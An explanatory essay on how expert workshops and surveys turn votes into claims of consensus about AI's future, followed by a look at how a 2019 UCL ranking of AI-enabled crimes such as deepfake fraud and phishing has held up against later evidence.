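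Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert. This would probably help, though models trained on much of the same text may share many of the same mistakes. Their framework also lets human experts step in and overrule the panel at any stage. The courts workshop could use a simulated panel cautiously by having it draft objections to each implication after the participants have cast a first private vote. The participants could then judge the objections on their merits, without having to count the model's five characters as five votes.

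## How a vote becomes a published consensus

After the last vote, someone has to put the result into words. In the courts workshop, 14 of the 20 participants put a sticker on "judges can no longer trust audio and video evidence", and the organiser might record exactly that. The draft report might then read "most participants saw fake evidence as a top concern", which is accurate but leaves out the number. If an editor shortens this to "participants agreed that judges will stop trusting recordings", it becomes wrong, because six people didn't choose the item and nobody voted on whether it will happen. Each version is only slightly simpler than the one before, so this can happen without anyone being dishonest.

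Three recent AI projects have published enough for readers to follow parts of this process.

### From 880 stories to a "rough consensus"

Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded, ran its AI in Journalism Futures project in early 2024. Anyone could submit a 300-word scenario of how AI might change journalism in the long run, and 880 people from about 70 countries did. Judges selected 40 of the entrants without knowing who they were, and the project invited 20 further guests. The people selected then wrote longer versions. The organisers extracted 102 driving forces from 45 of these and sorted them into 23 categories. In April, 60 people spent two days in Piedmont, Italy, using the categories to build new scenarios in small groups.

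The organisers produced the five final scenarios by grouping similar ideas, not by counting votes. They showed participants the groupings during the workshop and revised them afterwards. In the first scenario, AI gathers and writes the news almost without journalists. In the second, power passes to whoever knows what each person needs to know. In the third, AI informs some people very well and overwhelms others with noise. In the fourth, AI systems run the flow of information with little human control, and in the fifth, regulators and the public hold AI back.

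A scenario could be among the five even if participants thought it unlikely. Open Society Foundations reports that participants doubted AI would develop its own agency, yet one of the scenarios is called "AI with Its Own Agency and Power".

Participants agreed most strongly that AI would fundamentally transform how people get their information. The report calls this agreement near-unanimous but gives no number, and adds that nobody argued the potential was overblown. But most participants couldn't describe the transformation. Many of their scenarios still had websites, fixed articles and traffic from search engines. The report suggests that people lacked the concepts to picture anything very different. The invitation probably contributed to the agreement, since people who expected little change had less reason to write a story about it.

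Some detail was lost before the organisers began writing. About 35 participants gave feedback in the following weeks, and many said that the small groups' presentations to the whole workshop had left out their more creative and courageous ideas. Some also thought that people were more radical about AI and journalism in private than in public. Organisers who rely on the presentations will therefore tend to find more agreement than there was in the small-group discussions.

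The executive summary, which GPT-4 wrote and the authors lightly edited, leaves out more. It presents the near-unanimous agreement as a product of the workshop, whereas in the full text the authors call it their own interpretation of patterns in the applications and discussions, and say explicitly that it isn't an outcome of the scenario planning. The summary also omits the 20 invited guests. People make the same kind of mistake when they summarise, but many readers will see only the summary.

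In other ways the project was unusually open. The report names 57 participants, so readers can work out that six of the seven outside judges also attended, as did five people from Open Society Foundations or Soros investment funds. The report also includes a chapter on what its authors had missed, and they planned to publish the original scenarios in anonymous form.

### Why vaguer claims get more agreement

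It isn't surprising that nearly everyone accepted "AI will transform journalism" while few could say how. Suppose the organisers of the courts workshop asked the 20 participants about four claims:

| Claim | Participants who accept it |
|---|---|
| AI will have changed the courts by 2040 | 20 |
| AI will have changed how judges write rulings by 2040 | 17 |
| AI will draft most rulings in 2040 | 9 |
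| AI will draft most rulings in 2040, and judges will check only a few of them | 3 |

Anyone who accepts one of these claims should also accept the ones above it, so support can only stay the same or rise as the claims get vaguer. This is the rule behind the conjunction fallacy, applied to numbers of people instead of probabilities. An organiser who wants 90% agreement can nearly always get it by making the claim vaguer. A report could truthfully describe the same 20 people as unanimous about AI in the courts or as almost evenly split.

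Agreement can also come from ambiguity. All 20 participants might endorse "courts need strong safeguards against AI errors", although 11 mean that a judge should check every draft and nine mean that the law should forbid AI drafts. They would disagree about safeguards as soon as someone proposed a law, though they do agree on the weak claim that AI will change the courts.

Vague agreement still has some uses. A newspaper owner who hears that nearly all of 60 well-informed people expect fundamental change has a reason not to buy a printing press that takes 20 years to pay for itself, but still doesn't know what to buy instead. Organisers can make the result more useful by asking about the same subject at several levels of detail and publishing the level at which support drops below half.

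### The OECD's three lists of ten

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, launched its Expert Group on AI Futures in July 2023. Its 54 members came from governments, universities, civil society and companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the OECD's summary of the first meeting, they agreed that the group should respect diverging views and avoid a "forced consensus".

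In a survey that began that August, members rated 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions) from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability, meaning how much difference like-minded governments could make. A complete response required 262 ratings, and some members complained about the length.

The OECD's question was clearer than those in most workshops. The OECD told members to rate how important it was for governments to focus on an item, considering both the size and the probability of its effects. It also described what every second point on the importance scale meant. A 10 meant "the most important issue", so strictly speaking each member could give only one. But because each rating combined size and probability, readers can't tell whether a member expected an item's effects to be small but likely or large but unlikely.

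Staff calculated how much members disagreed about each item and presented early results in September 2023. They left the scores out of the public summary because answers were still arriving, and promised final results in later reports. The summary also omits the number of respondents.

The number of respondents matters most near a cut-off. Suppose the average ratings of 38 risks were spread evenly between 4 and 8, about 0.11 points apart. With 20 respondents, one person changing one rating by 3 points would move that risk's average by 0.15, enough to swap the tenth and eleventh risks. With 60 respondents, the same change would move the average by only 0.05.

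By June 2024 the OECD listed 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, so it had merged or dropped five risks and one option since the survey began. A draft report cut each list to ten, keeping 48% of the benefits, 26% of the risks and 15% of the policy options. A benefit therefore had to rank only in about the top half of its list to be included, while a risk had to rank in about the top quarter. In the early results, members had also rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits. A single list of the 20 most important benefits and risks might therefore have contained more risks, but separate lists of ten make the two look balanced.

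After the votes, members could comment on the draft, OECD staff would revise it, and a working party of government delegates would review it before publication. The abstract of the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) accordingly describes the report as "informed by" the group's insights and as a distillation of both research and expert opinion. PPC Land's article *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape* drops that caution and credits the report to the "collective wisdom of seventy leading AI specialists", though the lists began with a survey that some of those specialists may not have answered.

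#### Where the members disagreed

At the September 2023 meeting, some experts suggested keeping the consensus at a high level because specifics tended to divide people. The OECD gives one example of strong convergence, on controlling dangerous models while limiting concentrations of power. These goals can conflict, because strict controls on who may run powerful models could leave those models in the hands of the few companies able to comply. Members had disagreed about this in July, when some defended open-source models as a way to keep the technology from being locked up and others worried about misuse. Both sides could endorse the two goals together as long as they didn't have to decide which should take priority.

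Members also disagreed about whether nuclear weapons treaties were a good model for AI, and whether to prioritize broad governance questions over technical safety. Some proposed the Oxford Process, in which people debate a controversy until both sides accept a description of their disagreement as fair. Such a description is harder to produce than a statement that "views differed", but it would give policymakers much more information.

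Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans across a wide range of tasks, was especially divisive. Before the survey, the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) described a "broad consensus among experts" on planning for AGI, while acknowledging that they disagreed about its likelihood and timing. In June 2024, according to the OECD, "several" members wanted the group to study AGI more closely and "several" thought it already got too much attention. One suggested that big technology companies often drive the discussion to attract funding. In a group of more than 65, "several" might mean four people or 20, so readers can't tell which side was larger.

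In *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, DeMello reports that most participants at a November 2024 meeting hesitated to treat loss of control over advanced AI as a near-term priority. This is weak evidence, since he gives no count and relies on an account by his company's founder, who attended.

### A snapshot from Washington

On 29 and 30 July 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups, held a workshop with the Windfall Trust, which works on AI's economic effects. The 46 participants considered two scenarios for 2030. In "Slow", AI improves gradually, and workers mostly suffer from shorter hours and unstable earnings. In "Fast", jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. The organisers wanted to find actions that would be worth starting in 2026 in either scenario.

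The participants started with a list of draft recommendations. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026), a blog post from two days before the workshop, describes the list as covering subjects such as taxation, public investment and worker power. Members of a steering committee had helped to develop the list and the scenarios, and then took part in the workshop. Participants could change the list and add to it, but proposals already on it had an advantage over those first suggested on the second afternoon.

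Small groups discussed either the United States or the rest of the world, and participants then voted for the proposals they found most promising. Partnership on AI's online summary calls the results "a snapshot" of where support was building. It lists five recommendations for the United States and four global ones that drew more support, including wider collective bargaining and AI models trained on local data. It doesn't give vote counts or explain the voting rule, but refers readers to a longer readout.

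"Snapshot" is apt, because participants could easily vote differently after further discussion. But without the vote counts, readers can't tell whether a recommendation had 40 supporters or 12, or whether it narrowly beat a proposal that the summary leaves out.

Participants supported taxing the wealth that AI generates but couldn't agree on how. A proposal as vague as "tax AI wealth" can, like a merged item on a ballot, collect votes from people who want quite different taxes.

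To its credit, Partnership on AI reports the disagreements in some detail. American participants generally wanted more training in both futures, while those discussing the rest of the world thought it useful mainly in "Slow". Some participants opposed government stakes in AI companies, and others opposed pausing AI agents already in use.

Many participants also felt that the proposals might not be enough for the "Fast" future. Participants can vote a proposal the most promising on a list even if none of them thinks it would solve the problem. Organisers could find out how widespread the doubt was by asking separately whether each proposal would be sufficient in each future.

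The organisers planned further consultations before publishing final recommendations later in the year. That should improve the proposals, but it also means the July vote doesn't measure support for the final wording, so the organisers would need to ask people again.

Summaries can also omit the scenario behind a result. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* covers a different Washington workshop, where more than 40 people discussed a scenario for 2030 with fast economic growth and much higher underemployment. The brief reports that "policymakers predicted" rising unrest and falling fertility. But the participants were discussing what would happen in that scenario, not how likely it was.

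### What the Chatham House Rule hides

The Washington workshop and the OECD group's meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it or who else took part.

Partnership on AI used the rule so that participants could speak candidly. An employee of an AI company may believe her employer's products will destroy many jobs, but she probably won't say so if she will be named. A union official may privately accept that some jobs can't be saved. The feedback from the journalism workshop, where people noticed more radical views in private, suggests this protection is valuable.

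Because the objections are anonymous, readers can't take a speaker's interests into account. About a third of the participants in Washington came from industry. If most of the resistance to government stakes in AI companies came from people who work for those companies, it would mean something different than if it came from the unions. Readers also can't tell whether five objections came from five people or one.

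Organisers sometimes apply the rule more loosely. The OECD published the names and employers of people who attended the group's first meeting but didn't attribute remarks to them. This seems a sensible compromise if the participants consent, because readers learn who could have influenced the result and nobody has to answer for a particular comment.

The rule allows organisers to publish vote counts, the full list of items and the voting method, since none of these reveals who said what. Votes broken down by profession need more care. There were three judges in the courts workshop, and if all three rated fake recordings 10 out of 10, publishing their average would reveal each judge's vote to anyone who knew who had attended. The same would happen with 30 judges if they all gave a 10. Organisers can combine small groups until each has at least five members, and give a range such as "8 or higher"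 where everyone voted the same way.

### What organisers need to publish

A reader needs six kinds of information to check a claim of consensus. For the courts workshop, they would fit on about two pages, plus the list of items:

| What to publish | What it might look like | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations by type | 50 invited and 20 attended; 6 of 12 lawyers accepted, 5 of 8 AI researchers, and so on | Whether one profession or point of view dominated |
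| Every item | All 80 original notes, beside the 25 merged items | Whether merging changed the meaning or split the vote |
| The voting rule | The exact question; five dots each, on different items, placed in private; rule fixed beforehand | What a vote meant, and whether another rule would give another winner |
| The counts | Votes for all 25 items, including those that got none | How large the gaps were, especially near the cut-off |
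| Dissent | Objections to the leading items, in the objectors' own words | Whether the minority had a good argument |
| Who wrote the summary | Two of the organisers' staff; no participant approved the text | Whose interpretation it is |

Organisers already have nearly all of this by the end of the workshop, so publishing it takes little extra work. Printing exact counts with a warning about small differences is better than leaving them out. Organisers may reasonably worry that the counts will make a rough vote look like a precise measurement, and a newspaper could make a headline out of 14 votes against 13. But "drew more support" could describe the same one-vote gap, and readers wouldn't know how small it was.

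Some expert surveys already report percentages. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) found that, depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% of experts considered reporting safety incidents and sharing security information effective, and 62% to 87% considered outside audits before a model's release effective. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. If the survey had reported only that experts "supported" the measures, readers couldn't have seen that agreement was broader on feasibility than on effectiveness.

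Organisers who want to use the word "consensus" should define it in advance, as Saeri and colleagues did with their 90% threshold for ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. Otherwise it's tempting to wait for the results and choose a definition that the favourite items meet.

Readers should also check whether the organisation that publishes a report endorses its findings. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) carries a disclaimer that its findings don't necessarily represent the views of the Forum or of all its members. Newspapers will often attribute such findings to the Forum anyway, so organisers might do well to name the authors in the report's first paragraph.

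The sentence people quote may still overstate what the votes showed. Organisers can check this by sending the draft sentence to every participant and asking, "Does this sentence describe your view?" If 11 of the 20 participants in the courts workshop reply yes, six reply no and three don't answer, they can print those numbers beside the sentence, or rewrite it and ask again.

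## A 2019 ranking of AI-enabled crimes compared with events since

In February 2019, researchers at University College London (UCL) brought 31 people together for two days to rank the ways criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. The participants ranked fake audio and video first. That choice seems sound now that police forces regularly warn people about cloned voices, but the rest of the ranking has a more mixed record. The ranking is useful to check because the organisers explained their method in some detail and just over half of the 15 years have passed.

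### How the groups rated the crimes

The organisers described the workshop in a 2020 paper, *AI-enabled future crime*. Fourteen delegates were academics, ten came from the police, defence and other parts of the public sector, and seven from private companies. Most were based in Britain. The organisers had collected examples of AI crime from research, the news and fiction, and they opened each of the four main sessions with a briefing on possible crimes. The delegates then worked in mixed groups of four to six to rate these crimes and any others they had thought of themselves.

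Each group gave every crime four separate ratings:

- **Harm** to victims or society, assuming the crime could be carried out.
- **Profit**, meaning how far the crime would achieve the criminal's aim. The aim could be money, but also terror or damage to someone's reputation.
- **Achievability**, given the technology, data and skill required.
- **Difficulty of defeat**, which the paper confusingly calls "defeatability", so that a high score means the crime is hard to stop.

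Separating harm from achievability was a good decision, because it avoided the ambiguity of a single rating for importance.

For each rating, the group arranged the crimes on a Q-sort grid with 16 places:

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of places | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On the harm grid, the most harmful crime went in the single place on the right and the least harmful in the single place on the left. The grid saves time because people don't have to argue about the exact order of the crimes in the middle. It also stops a group from rating everything as terrible. But the scores are only relative. If all 16 crimes were devastating, one would still get −3, and if all were trivial, one would still get +3.

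Afterwards the organisers merged similar crimes, such as "drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", and averaged the groups' scores. They then rescaled the averages so that each of the four ratings had the same spread.

The paper gives inconsistent numbers of groups and crimes. The text gives six groups and the caption of the results figure gives five, but five groups of at most six could not include all 31 people. The abstract gives 18 crimes, but the paper describes 20. Both numbers are more than 16, so apparently no group could fit all the crimes on one grid. A crime's score therefore depended partly on which other crimes its groups happened to compare it with.

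### Turning four ratings into one

The organisers combined the ratings in pairs. They took achievability plus difficulty of defeat as a measure of how likely a crime was to succeed, and harm plus profit as a measure of its impact. A crime's overall score was the smaller of these two sums. Here is how that works for three crimes against the courts, with invented scores:

| Crime | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat | Harm | Profit | Smaller sum | All four added |
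|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked recordings in evidence | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Forged court fines | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sabotage of court software | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 3.0 |

The organisers' rule puts the faked recordings first, the fines second and the sabotage last. Adding all four ratings reverses that order. Ranking by harm alone puts the sabotage first, the recordings second and the fines last.

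Using the smaller sum makes sense because a devastating crime isn't much of a threat if nobody can carry it out. But the rule makes the ranking depend heavily on the technology available at the time. If better AI raised the achievability of the sabotage from −0.7 to 0.7, its score would rise from −0.2 to 1.2, and it would go from last to first without becoming more harmful.

Grouping profit with harm is also debatable. Criminals commit profitable crimes more often, so profit is arguably a better indicator of likelihood than of impact. And when the criminal's aim is to cause harm, as in terrorism, the rule counts much of the harm twice.

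### The ranking

The organisers sorted the crimes into eight levels, and grouped these into high, medium and low concern:

| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular victim); disruption of AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Military robots; fraudulent "AI" products; corrupting the data that AI learns from; learning-based cyberattacks; autonomous attack drones; cutting people off from online services; tricking face recognition; market manipulation |
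| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; AI-written fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forgery |

Impersonation came first overall and scored highly on all four ratings, so it would probably have been at or near the top under most ways of combining them. The positions of the others depend more on the method. Delegates rated the harm from tailored phishing only slightly above average, for example, and thought attacks with driverless vehicles would be fairly easy to stop with ordinary barriers. Forgery, meaning fake art or music, came last.

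UCL publicised the result in a press release headed *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). A deepfake is realistic fake audio, video or imagery made with AI. In *AI enabled future crime*, a blog post for the Police Foundation, Greatrix also wrote that fake audio and video "topped the list", but called the results "necessarily speculative". Both headlines omit that the ranking averaged five or six grids and that the organisers thought they had too little data to analyse how the groups differed.

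By late 2026, the main items could be sorted like this:

| Borne out | Partly borne out | Not seen so far | Underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud; tailored phishing | AI-written fake news; large-scale blackmail | Driverless vehicles as weapons; major disruption of AI-controlled systems | Sexual imagery made without consent; AI-assisted cyberattacks |

### Impersonation fraud and phishing

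The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most detailed figures. They come from complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and 2025 was the first year the FBI counted those involving AI.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
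| Romance and similar confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Scams that imitate the voice of a relative in distress, probably the best-known use of cloned voices, accounted for only a little over $5 million.

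The true figures could be much higher, because many victims never complain and others don't know that AI was involved. The FBI takes the large gap between AI-related and total investment losses as showing that victims often don't realise scammers used AI. But the gap would also exist if most investment scammers weren't using AI. Some of the $632 million may belong to a different crime on the UCL list, since a victim could mention AI because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading system.

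A single theft can also exceed a year of reported losses from one type of AI-related fraud. According to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, which cites Reuters, criminals took €95 million from the private bank Fideuram by impersonating executives, partly with a cloned voice. The authorities recovered about €53 million. The loss before recovery was more than three times the FBI's figure for all AI-related business email fraud in 2025.

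Police statements are better evidence of concern about AI impersonation than of how common it is. In CityNews' *‘It’s very effective’* (2026), a Toronto detective says that one in six of about 17,000 fraud reports that year involved impersonation and that AI is helping the criminals, but he doesn't say how many of the cases involved AI. Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026) covers an Interpol campaign to raise awareness of such scams. But Czech police told Lupa.cz, for *Přesvědčit oběť, aby peníze poslala sama* (2026), that fraudsters who pose as family members now usually do it by text message, which doesn't require a cloned voice.

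AI impersonation has become a serious crime, as the delegates expected, though nobody knows exactly how large it is. The item was broad, covering calls from fake relatives, attempts to get into secure systems, and fake videos of public figures. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) argues that researchers mostly prepared for the fake videos, and that this threat hasn't arrived as predicted. No deepfake video is documented to have decided any of the many national elections of 2024. The most-cited possible exception, in Slovakia in 2023, was an audio recording. A delegate who ranked impersonation first because of elections has been less accurate than one who was thinking of bank transfers, but both get the same credit for the ranking.

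However, Raza's paper overstates the trend in fraud. It cites the FBI for losses "in the billions" and rapid growth, but the FBI's AI-related total is under $1 billion, and there is no earlier total to compare it with.

Tailored phishing is harder to measure, since people can rarely tell whether a language model wrote an email. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints in the FBI's report involved AI, which probably reflects what victims can detect more than what criminals do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfakes, because the task is well within AI's abilities and several sources report criminals using it. This is reasonable evidence that AI has contributed, but it doesn't show how much.

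### Fake news and blackmail

AI-written propaganda exists. The *International AI Safety Report* cites confirmed uses in covert influence campaigns, and the Accelerated Capability Environment's *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI*, about work for the British Home Office, lists disinformation among the problems that generative AI is already accelerating. It's much less clear that the propaganda has had the political effects that led delegates to rate its harm as high, because fake articles can be produced in huge numbers and still have few readers.

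The delegates imagined blackmail in which AI searches large collections of personal data for compromising information about each of many victims. Sexual extortion is the form that has grown most visibly. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025, and The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy* reports that cases in Europe are still rising sharply. In a passage on child sexual abuse, *«Καμπανάκι» Europol* (2026), from the Greek newspaper Τα Νέα, adds that reports of financial extortion rose by about 70% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

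Those numbers are alarming, but most don't separate crimes that used AI from crimes that didn't. In the FBI's data, 1,764 of 89,129 extortion complaints were AI-related. The *International AI Safety Report* finds little expert consensus on how common AI-enabled extortion is, partly because victims are reluctant to come forward. The delegates had given the same reason for thinking blackmail would be hard to defeat.

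### What hasn't happened so far

No terrorist appears to have used a driverless car as a weapon. The attackers in several deadly vehicle attacks since 2019, including one in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, drove the vehicles themselves. In 2019 the organisers could point out that fully driverless cars weren't yet available. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so a complete lack of vehicles no longer explains the absence of attacks. A better explanation may be that driverless cars are harder to misuse than ordinary cars, which are easy to get.

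It is also hard to find a clear case of an attack on an AI-controlled system causing the large disruptions that delegates imagined, such as power failures or gridlock. They had rated these crimes relatively hard to achieve, because an attacker would usually need detailed knowledge of the system.

The workshop looked ahead to 2034, so neither item is wrong yet. A single attack could also justify a high rating. If delegates had given a 10% chance of an attack with a driverless vehicle by 2034, seven years without one would hardly count against that estimate. But they gave no probabilities, so it's impossible to say how much those years should count.

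Preparing for a highly rated crime that never happens needn't waste much money. Barriers that stop a driverless car will also stop one with a driver. The organisers suggested looking first at crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat, and by that standard barriers were a sensible purchase whether or not a driverless attack ever came.

### Sexual imagery and the problem of scale

The ranking's largest omission is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, which the paper's account of impersonation doesn't mention either. The nearest item was probably AI-assisted stalking, which also covered domestic abuse and coercive relationships. Delegates rated that item low.

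The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate imagery of them without their consent. In a country with 50 million adults, that share would be 1.1 million victims, though the survey's respondents may not be typical. The report also cites findings that 15% of British adults have seen pornographic deepfake images and that most "nudify" apps explicitly target women.

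Children are among both the victims and the offenders. According to Raza, a 2024 scandal in South Korea involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Changes in what the charity looked for or received could explain part of this 260-fold rise, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

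By March 2025, practitioners were discussing AI-generated abuse images as a current crime. Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, describe a British workshop that month where participants considered a study of 3,512 such images from one dark-web forum. The study's assessors found 90% of them realistic enough to fall under the same law as real images.

The organisers say stalking was rated low because it focuses on single individuals and so has no real scope to operate at scale, though they call it extremely damaging to its victims. But a crime can also reach an enormous scale when many people each target one victim. Ten thousand teenagers who each target a classmate produce as many victims as one blackmailer who targets 10,000 people. Delegates who were asked to imagine what a clever criminal could do with AI would naturally think of the blackmailer. Asking how many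 people might be willing and able to commit each crime would have drawn attention to the teenagers.

### Cyberattacks

Delegates thought learning-based cyberattacks would be harmful and profitable, but weren't sure criminals could carry them out. Under the organisers' formula, a low achievability score can keep a crime low in the ranking however harmful it is.

Those doubts look too strong now. The *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. It describes an intrusion, reported by an AI developer in November 2025, in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but says that nobody had reported an attack carried out by AI from start to finish. Clubic's *Le rapport choc d'Europol sur la cybercriminalité en 2026* (2026) reports that in April, Europol considered criminals to be still developing AI that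 can run a whole criminal operation. According to *Artificial intelligence*, by TRM Labs, a company that investigates cryptocurrency crime, the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack, which locks a victim's files until they pay, was in July 2026.

The evidence about harm is weaker. According to the Safety Report, AI's contribution to the growth in data theft and ransomware has been limited and probably secondary to other causes. The FBI recorded only 16 AI-related ransomware complaints in 2025, with no reported losses. So the delegates underrated what attackers could do with AI, but it's too early to conclude that cyberattacks should have ranked above, for example, blackmail.

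The delegates' other low ratings mostly look reasonable. Burglar robots haven't become a noticeable problem. AI is far better at producing images and music than it was in 2019, but forged art hasn't become one of the main AI crimes.

### Growth doesn't prove that the rank was right

A crime's growth since 2019 doesn't by itself show that the workshop ranked it well. AI has improved so much since then, and so many more people use it, that almost any crime it can help with was likely to grow. Someone who had ranked AI-written fake reviews first could point to growth too.

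A rank compares one crime with the others. To show that impersonation deserved first place, someone would need to measure the harm from all 18 or 20 crimes in the same way, weighing money lost against harms such as humiliation and fear. Nobody has done this. If impersonation fraud had grown tenfold while sexual imagery grew a hundredfold, the delegates would have been right that impersonation would grow but could still have ranked the wrong crime first.

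Even the growth of AI-enabled crime is often hard to establish. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 or over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. An increase that large in two years is probably due partly to changes in how people report phishing or how the FBI classifies complaints. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found 296 deepfake incidents in a public database covering March 2017 to September 2025, but the database relies on media reports, and no regulator counts such incidents. In Britain, *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) called for a new taskforce to collate police data on criminals' use of AI.

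### What the 2019 headlines would have predicted

The organisers acknowledged weaknesses in their ranking. They wrote that current events, including worries about election interference and disinformation, had clearly shaped the discussions, and that some of these concerns might prove temporary or parochial. The crimes varied greatly in scale and specificity. Delegates could read "harm" and "profit" in different ways, and the profit from a terrorist attack isn't really comparable with the profit from embezzlement. The organisers decided how to weight the four ratings only during the later analysis, and they call their choice "only broadly indicative".

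The influence of the news raises the question of whether the workshop did better than someone who had merely read the papers. Suppose a reader in February 2019 assumed that future AI crimes would be AI versions of whatever was already in the headlines:

| In the news by February 2019 | AI version | Workshop's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Faked videos of famous people | Audio and video impersonation | High |
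| Vehicle attacks in Nice, Berlin, London and elsewhere | Driverless vehicles as weapons | High |
| Phishing emails | Tailored phishing | High |
| Emails threatening to release sexual videos | Large-scale blackmail | High |
| Disinformation in elections | AI-written fake news | High |
| Drones that disrupted Gatwick Airport | Autonomous attack drones | Medium |

This list contains five of the workshop's six high-rated crimes. Like the workshop's ranking, it would have been clearly right about impersonation and phishing and, so far, wrong about driverless vehicles. During the workshop, a story broke about a text generator whose creators thought it might be too dangerous to release, and the organisers cite it in support of the high achievability rating for fake news.

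The workshop did add some useful detail. The organisers expected interactive impersonations to follow the scripted ones of 2019, and they described criminals impersonating people to get money from their elderly parents. Even that was partly an extrapolation, because Greatrix points out that criminals in Mexico had already run the same scam with actors.

The workshop's largest omission was sexual imagery, which an even simpler method would have caught. The word "deepfakes" comes from a Reddit user who, as Raza recounts, released face-swapped videos in late 2017 that mostly put celebrities into pornography without their consent. Anyone who assumed that people would keep using the technology this way, and that it would get easier to use, would have ranked sexual imagery near the top.

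The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workshop, because it's easy to choose the right headlines in 2026. A reader in 2019 might have picked stories about face recognition or hacked cars instead. Organisers can avoid this problem by asking an outsider to write a list from the past year's news before the workshop begins, and publishing both lists so others can compare them later.

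## How other rankings and expert forecasts have fared

One ranking can do well or badly by luck, so it helps to look at others. Conservation scientists have come closest to testing the method of ranking issues by importance and surprise. They have published a yearly list of emerging issues since 2009 and later went back to check the first one.

### Horizon scans in conservation

*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* describes horizon scanning as a systematic search for threats and opportunities that aren't well recognised in a field but could be significant in the medium or long term. Climate change as a whole is too well known among conservationists to qualify, but four of the 15 issues for 2014 concerned less familiar aspects of it.

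In recent scans, each of about 25 participants asks colleagues for ideas and submits a few. Everyone then privately scores every issue from 1 to 1,000, giving high scores only to issues that are both little known and likely to have large effects. The organisers turn each person's scores into ranks so that generous scorers don't get extra influence. They keep the top 35 or so and ask two people to look into the evidence on each. The group then meets to discuss these issues, everyone privately scores them again, and the top 15 are published.

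This procedure is better than most dot votes, mainly because somebody checks the evidence between the two rounds of scoring. But because novelty and importance are combined in a single score, readers can't tell whether an issue with a middling score is new and fairly minor, or serious and fairly well known.

*Ten Years On* (2019), by William Sutherland and colleagues, reviewed the 15 issues from the 2009 scan:

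| Effects ten years later | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread | 5 |
| Moderate | 6 |
| Low | 1 |
| Issue hadn't emerged | 3 |

The five with widespread effects included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensors for monitoring the environment. Microplastics were an impressive choice because few people outside marine science had heard of them in 2009.

The reviewers were checking their own scan, though, and they judged each issue by its development in scientific papers and the news, which measure attention more directly than effects on wildlife. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that some questions people considered highly relevant, including several about freshwater ecosystems, had attracted few review articles in a decade. An issue that "hasn't emerged" could therefore be unimportant, or researchers could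 have neglected it.

The scan may also have caused some of the attention. One of its stated purposes is to raise awareness, and a biologist who reads about microplastics in a leading journal may decide to study them. That would be a success for the organisers, but it would also make the scan look better at prediction than it was.

Later summaries have made the result sound firmer. The 2019 review says that five topics "appeared to have had widespread salience and effects". *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* says that the same topics "have become major global issues".

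### The issues that didn't make the list

Eleven of the 15 issues (73%) had at least moderate effects. Whether that is good depends on what happened to the issues that participants rejected. Suppose there were 60 of them, and someone had checked those too:

| | Had at least moderate effects | Didn't | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 chosen issues (actual) | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| 60 rejected issues, first possibility | 15 | 45 | 25% |
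| 60 rejected issues, second possibility | 44 | 16 | 73% |

In the first case, the scoring was very good at picking out issues that would grow. In the second, choosing 15 issues at random from the long list would have worked equally well, so the participants would deserve credit for a good long list but not for their ranking. The published results are consistent with both cases, and the information needed to tell them apart is also missing for the 2019 ranking of AI-enabled crimes.

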